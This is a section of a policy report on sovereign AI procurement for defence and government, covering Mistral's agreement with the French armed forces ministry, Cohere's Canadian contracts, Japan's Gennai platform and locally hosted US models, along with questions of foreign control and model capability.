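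## France, Canada and others: domestic labs and locally hosted models

Unlike Britain, France has a domestically owned company that trains large general-purpose models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Three French researchers founded the French company, Mistral AI, in April 2023 after working for large American technology companies. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified under oath in May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), is an unusually frank account of what a domestic lab can offer an army and where it still relies on foreigners.

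### The French framework agreement

France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it in January. A framework agreement sets terms under which many bodies can place orders, so it does not commit the ministry to buying a particular amount of software. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*.

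The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated public bodies use Mistral's models, software and services. The affiliated bodies include the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the arrangement. France created AMIAD in May 2024, and the agency sets policy and builds and deploys AI for the forces, according to AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence officers. AMIAD had already signed a memorandum with Mistral in March 2025, and Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists robotics and embedded systems among their joint research subjects.

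Mistral said its products would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models on defence data, Marchandon reported for Reuters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on specialised material, such as naval orders, so that it handles the vocabulary and formats better. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral can install its software on a customer's machines and charge for a licence and technical help. If the ministry runs the software on its own machines, Mistral cannot read the requests or switch the model off from Paris.

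The French armed forces ministry can run AI models on a classified machine now known as Asgard. It announced the machine in October 2024, calling it Europe's largest classified computing capacity for AI (Ministère des Armées (2024)). The French telecommunications company Orange won the contract together with the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

According to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), AMIAD's uses for Mistral range from drafting arms contracts to planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a unit of military robots. US staff do paperwork similar to contract drafting on GenAI.mil. A mistake in a naval plan or a robot's instructions could do much more harm than one in a contract, and the ministry does not seem to have published error rates for any of these uses. Army Recognition gives a longer list, which includes translating manuals and searching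 maintenance records, but it is guessing at what the army might do.

For everyday office work, the ministry also has GenIAl.intradef, a platform its own experts developed. The ministry opened it to civilian and military staff in early 2025 (Ministère des Armées, 2025), ten months before GenAI.mil launched. The platform offers a chatbot, translation, summaries and help with drafting on the ministry's internal network, according to Bibliothèque des initiatives (2025), a French civil service catalogue.

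### Getting the model into weapons and command systems

A frigate or command post can make little use of a model on a ministry server unless someone connects it to the equipment on site, which comes mostly from large defence companies. France's arms procurement agency, the DGA, awarded Airbus a contract of up to €50 million in December 2025 to add AI to weapons, communications and other systems that Airbus had supplied (Airbus (2025)). Airbus separately signed an aeronautics agreement with Mistral in May 2026 and extended it to cybersecurity in November, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). Airbus has not said that the DGA contract will use Mistral's models.

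Those companies could slow the shift to AI by selling closed systems that only they can modify. The DGA is therefore rewriting its contract clauses to require open designs that can integrate AI from start-ups and AMIAD (La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026)). This may matter as much as the Mistral agreement, because it would also let the armed forces replace Mistral.

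On 19 June 2026 the French government declared defence AI an "essential security interest", which under European law lets it use exceptional purchasing procedures. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, said some purchases would take weeks instead of months. But the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) defines defence AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force. That definition clearly covers Pendragon but would be hard to apply to an assistant for drafting contracts. Faster purchases may also mean fewer rival bids, which would favour a national champion like Mistral.

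Selling the approach to other Europeans has been harder. Mistral works with Thales and Safran on Arcadia, France's alternative to Palantir's Maven, but the project failed to win European Union funding. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that it was, for the time being, "deemed too typically French". Mistral could also reach other European buyers through Helsing, a German company that makes drones and military AI. In February 2025 the two companies agreed a research partnership to develop models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into actions, but it did not commit any government to buy the result.

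### What France controls, and what it does not

France avoids the dispute that led the Pentagon to remove Claude. Mensch said Mistral claims no say over how the armed forces ultimately use its products, because it lacks the democratic legitimacy to tell them what they may do. It sees its role as advising them on how reliable the tools are.

This gives the ministry roughly what the Pentagon wanted from an "all lawful uses" clause. It also leaves French law and the ministry's own rules as the only limits on, for example, how much autonomy Pendragon's robots have. If the ministry ignored a warning about reliability, Mistral would apparently have no contractual way to stop it.

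Other European buyers would not share France's control, though. Mensch said that Mistral works with some of France's allies and that export controls apply because its technology has both civilian and military uses. A German or Dutch ministry that replaced an American model with Mistral's would therefore need to trust the French government instead of the US government. It might well prefer that, but it would still have to consider what would happen if its own government and France's disagreed.

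Some French politicians worry about foreign ownership of Mistral. One member of parliament complained in a written question (Assemblée nationale) that its main investors are not European. Mensch testified that US venture capital funds hold less than 30% of the company. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, became its largest shareholder in September 2025. Mensch said Mistral refuses takeover offers and intends to list on a stock exchange. An American minority stake does not let Washington cut off access to Mistral's models, but a sale of the whole company to an American buyer could put later models under US export law.

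Hardware is a more serious dependence, because Mistral trains and runs its models on chips designed by the American company NVIDIA. After the US export order on Anthropic's models in June, the economy minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that in defence France must depend only on itself (Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*). He also confirmed that ChapsVision, a French company, would replace Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. But when asked whether Europe can compete in AI without relying on outsiders, Mensch said it obviously cannot. He wants Europe to sell enough technology abroad to have some leverage over its suppliers. A chip embargo would leave the ministry's existing models running, so it would have years to respond, whereas the June order cut off Anthropic's customers in an evening.

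### Canada and Japan: mostly civil service work

Canada also has a domestic lab, Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. Its August 2025 agreement with the federal government was about public services, and *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025) presents it as a chance to explore how sovereign AI could improve them. A government spokesperson told Global News that the agreement was an "early-stage collaboration" with no formal deadlines.

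Small purchases followed. In February 2026 Shared Services Canada, which runs federal IT, signed a deal to use Cohere's technology in the government's internal AI assistant (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant*). In March the department gave Cohere a one-year software contract without a competition (Government of Canada, *Contract Details*). The contract was worth C$1.356 million, about 0.06% of the C$2.17 billion the department planned to spend on IT that year. Hemmadi reports in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* that the innovation department has since bought North, Cohere's platform for building AI agents, for up to 1,400 staff.

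In defence, Cohere mostly works through other companies. Canadian Defence Review reports that the Canadian arm of the French company Thales uses Cohere's models in a partnership on naval maintenance and support. An official told The Logic that the crew can "talk to the ship" with no data leaving it, which matters on a vessel that may have to keep radio silence. Vanguard reports that Calian, a Canadian defence contractor, is evaluating Cohere's North for military training and decision-making. The Logic also reported that Cohere has a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to the NSA, which is probably Cohere's most sensitive government customer. Canada has not announced an agreement covering all its armed forces, as France has.

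Japan combines domestic and American models on one government platform. Its Digital Agency announced in October 2025 that staff would be able to use OpenAI's models through Gennai, the government's in-house AI service. Two months later it said it would add a translation model from Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, and it has invited other Japanese developers to offer models. A mixed platform lets officials compare models on real work and gives Japanese labs a customer, while keeping an American model for jobs the Japanese models do badly. Gennai is for government office work, not military operations, so it is weak evidence of what Japan's forces would do in a crisis.

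| Arrangement | Main purpose | Defence or civil? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and the French armed forces ministry | Models and software for the forces and affiliated bodies | Defence |
| Cohere and the Canadian government, August 2025 | Testing AI in public services | Civil |
| Cohere and the Communications Security Establishment | Not disclosed | Intelligence and cyber |
| Cohere and Thales Canada | Supporting navy ships | Defence, through a contractor |
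| OpenAI and Japan's Digital Agency | Office work | Civil |

France also has a civil programme, for which the economy ministry and the government's digital directorate arranged a trial of Mistral Medium across ministries (Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025)). In June 2026 France extended a set of AI tools to all civil servants and barred them from using ChatGPT, according to Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026).

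### American models inside the customer's borders

US companies also compete for governments that want local control but have no domestic lab like Mistral. OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, offers to help build data centres in the partner country, where data can stay under local rules, and to supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and services. Partner countries help pay for the centres and invest in Stargate, OpenAI's wider data-centre project. OpenAI said it would coordinate the deals with the US government.

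In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, an example of this approach. Public-sector staff were to use OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's cloud technology in Germany. The announced customers were public administrations and research institutions, so this was also a civilian project. Google offers a more isolated option, a version of Gemini that runs on hardware cut off from the internet.

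The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American courts order US companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored, including in Germany. Mistral's public affairs director, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told the French inquiry that a "sovereign" cloud should therefore be free of both foreign control and American jurisdiction. Mistral would gain from that definition, but she is right that who runs the machines matters as much as where they are. Having a German company run them reduces the risk, provided the American supplier cannot access them.

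Local hosting may make it easier for the US government to block a new version of a model through export controls, because sending a model's weights abroad is more clearly an export than answering a foreigner's question online. The June order on Anthropic applied worldwide, so it would have covered a data centre in Germany. A copy already in the customer's country would keep working only if the customer could run it without the American company's help.

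The table assumes that the government runs the open-weight or domestic model on its own machines.

| Option | Foreign access to data | Remote shut-off | Loss of updates | Weaker capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model hosted abroad | Remains | Remains | Remains | Removed |
| US model hosted locally | Reduced, or removed if the supplier has no access | Removed only if the customer can run it alone | Remains | Mostly removed |
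| Open-weight model | Removed | Removed | Remains for new versions, though the customer can modify its copy | Remains |
| Domestic lab's model | Removed | Removed | Reduced, unless the lab fails or a foreign company buys it | Remains |

A domestic lab's model is often open-weight too, since Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. The main difference is that a domestic lab can send security-cleared staff to adapt and secure its model. But a government that buys everything from one national lab may pay more and wait longer for improvements, and it is as exposed to that lab's business failing as the Pentagon would be if it relied on a single supplier.

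### How good a model defence needs

The Chinese open-weight models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. Mistral Large 4, Mistral's newest large model, may be further behind.

Models can improve a lot in a few months. On CyScenarioBench, the public Claude Opus 5.5 completed more than twice the share of attacks in October that the restricted Mythos Preview completed in April, though the tasks may not have been identical.

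Mistral will find it hard to close the gap. Mensch said the company would spend €1 billion on research and development in 2026, and that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $10 billion a year. At that price, the entire research budget would pay for little more than a tenth of a gigawatt. Mistral hopes to reach a gigawatt by 2029, but Mensch said even that would not be enough. Defence contracts won't make up the difference, because all French public bodies account for only about 10% of its revenue.

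For most staff work, the gap between weaker and stronger models doesn't matter much. An older model can translate a maintenance manual, and a French officer is better off with a weaker model on a classified network than with a stronger one they may not use for the same question. Fine-tuning on defence data may also help a weaker general model outperform a stronger one on narrow tasks, though the French ministry has published no comparison.

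Cyber defence is different because attackers choose their own models. A hostile service with a better model may find a way into a French network that French tools missed. Mensch disputes that Mistral is behind in this area. He accused an American rival of "marketing of fear" and said Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities publicly credited to Claude Mythos.

He may be right about those vulnerabilities, but finding a known flaw is easier than searching millions of lines of code without knowing whether there is one. The claim also leaves out building exploits, the skill in which Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be most clearly ahead. A ministry needs that skill to work out which of a thousand suspected flaws an attacker could use. Mistral could settle much of the argument by letting an outside body run its models and Mythos on the same unfamiliar code.

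Mensch's stronger argument is about secrecy. He said it was unthinkable for Mythos to scan the French army's code, since an American company might then hold a list of the weaknesses in French weapons. That is a good reason to use a domestic model for secret code, even if it misses some flaws. The argument does not apply to the open-source software in military systems, which anyone can already read. France could scan that software with the best American model it can get, send the fixes to its forces, and use Mistral for its secret code. If Washington cut off the American model, France's scans would continue but get worse.
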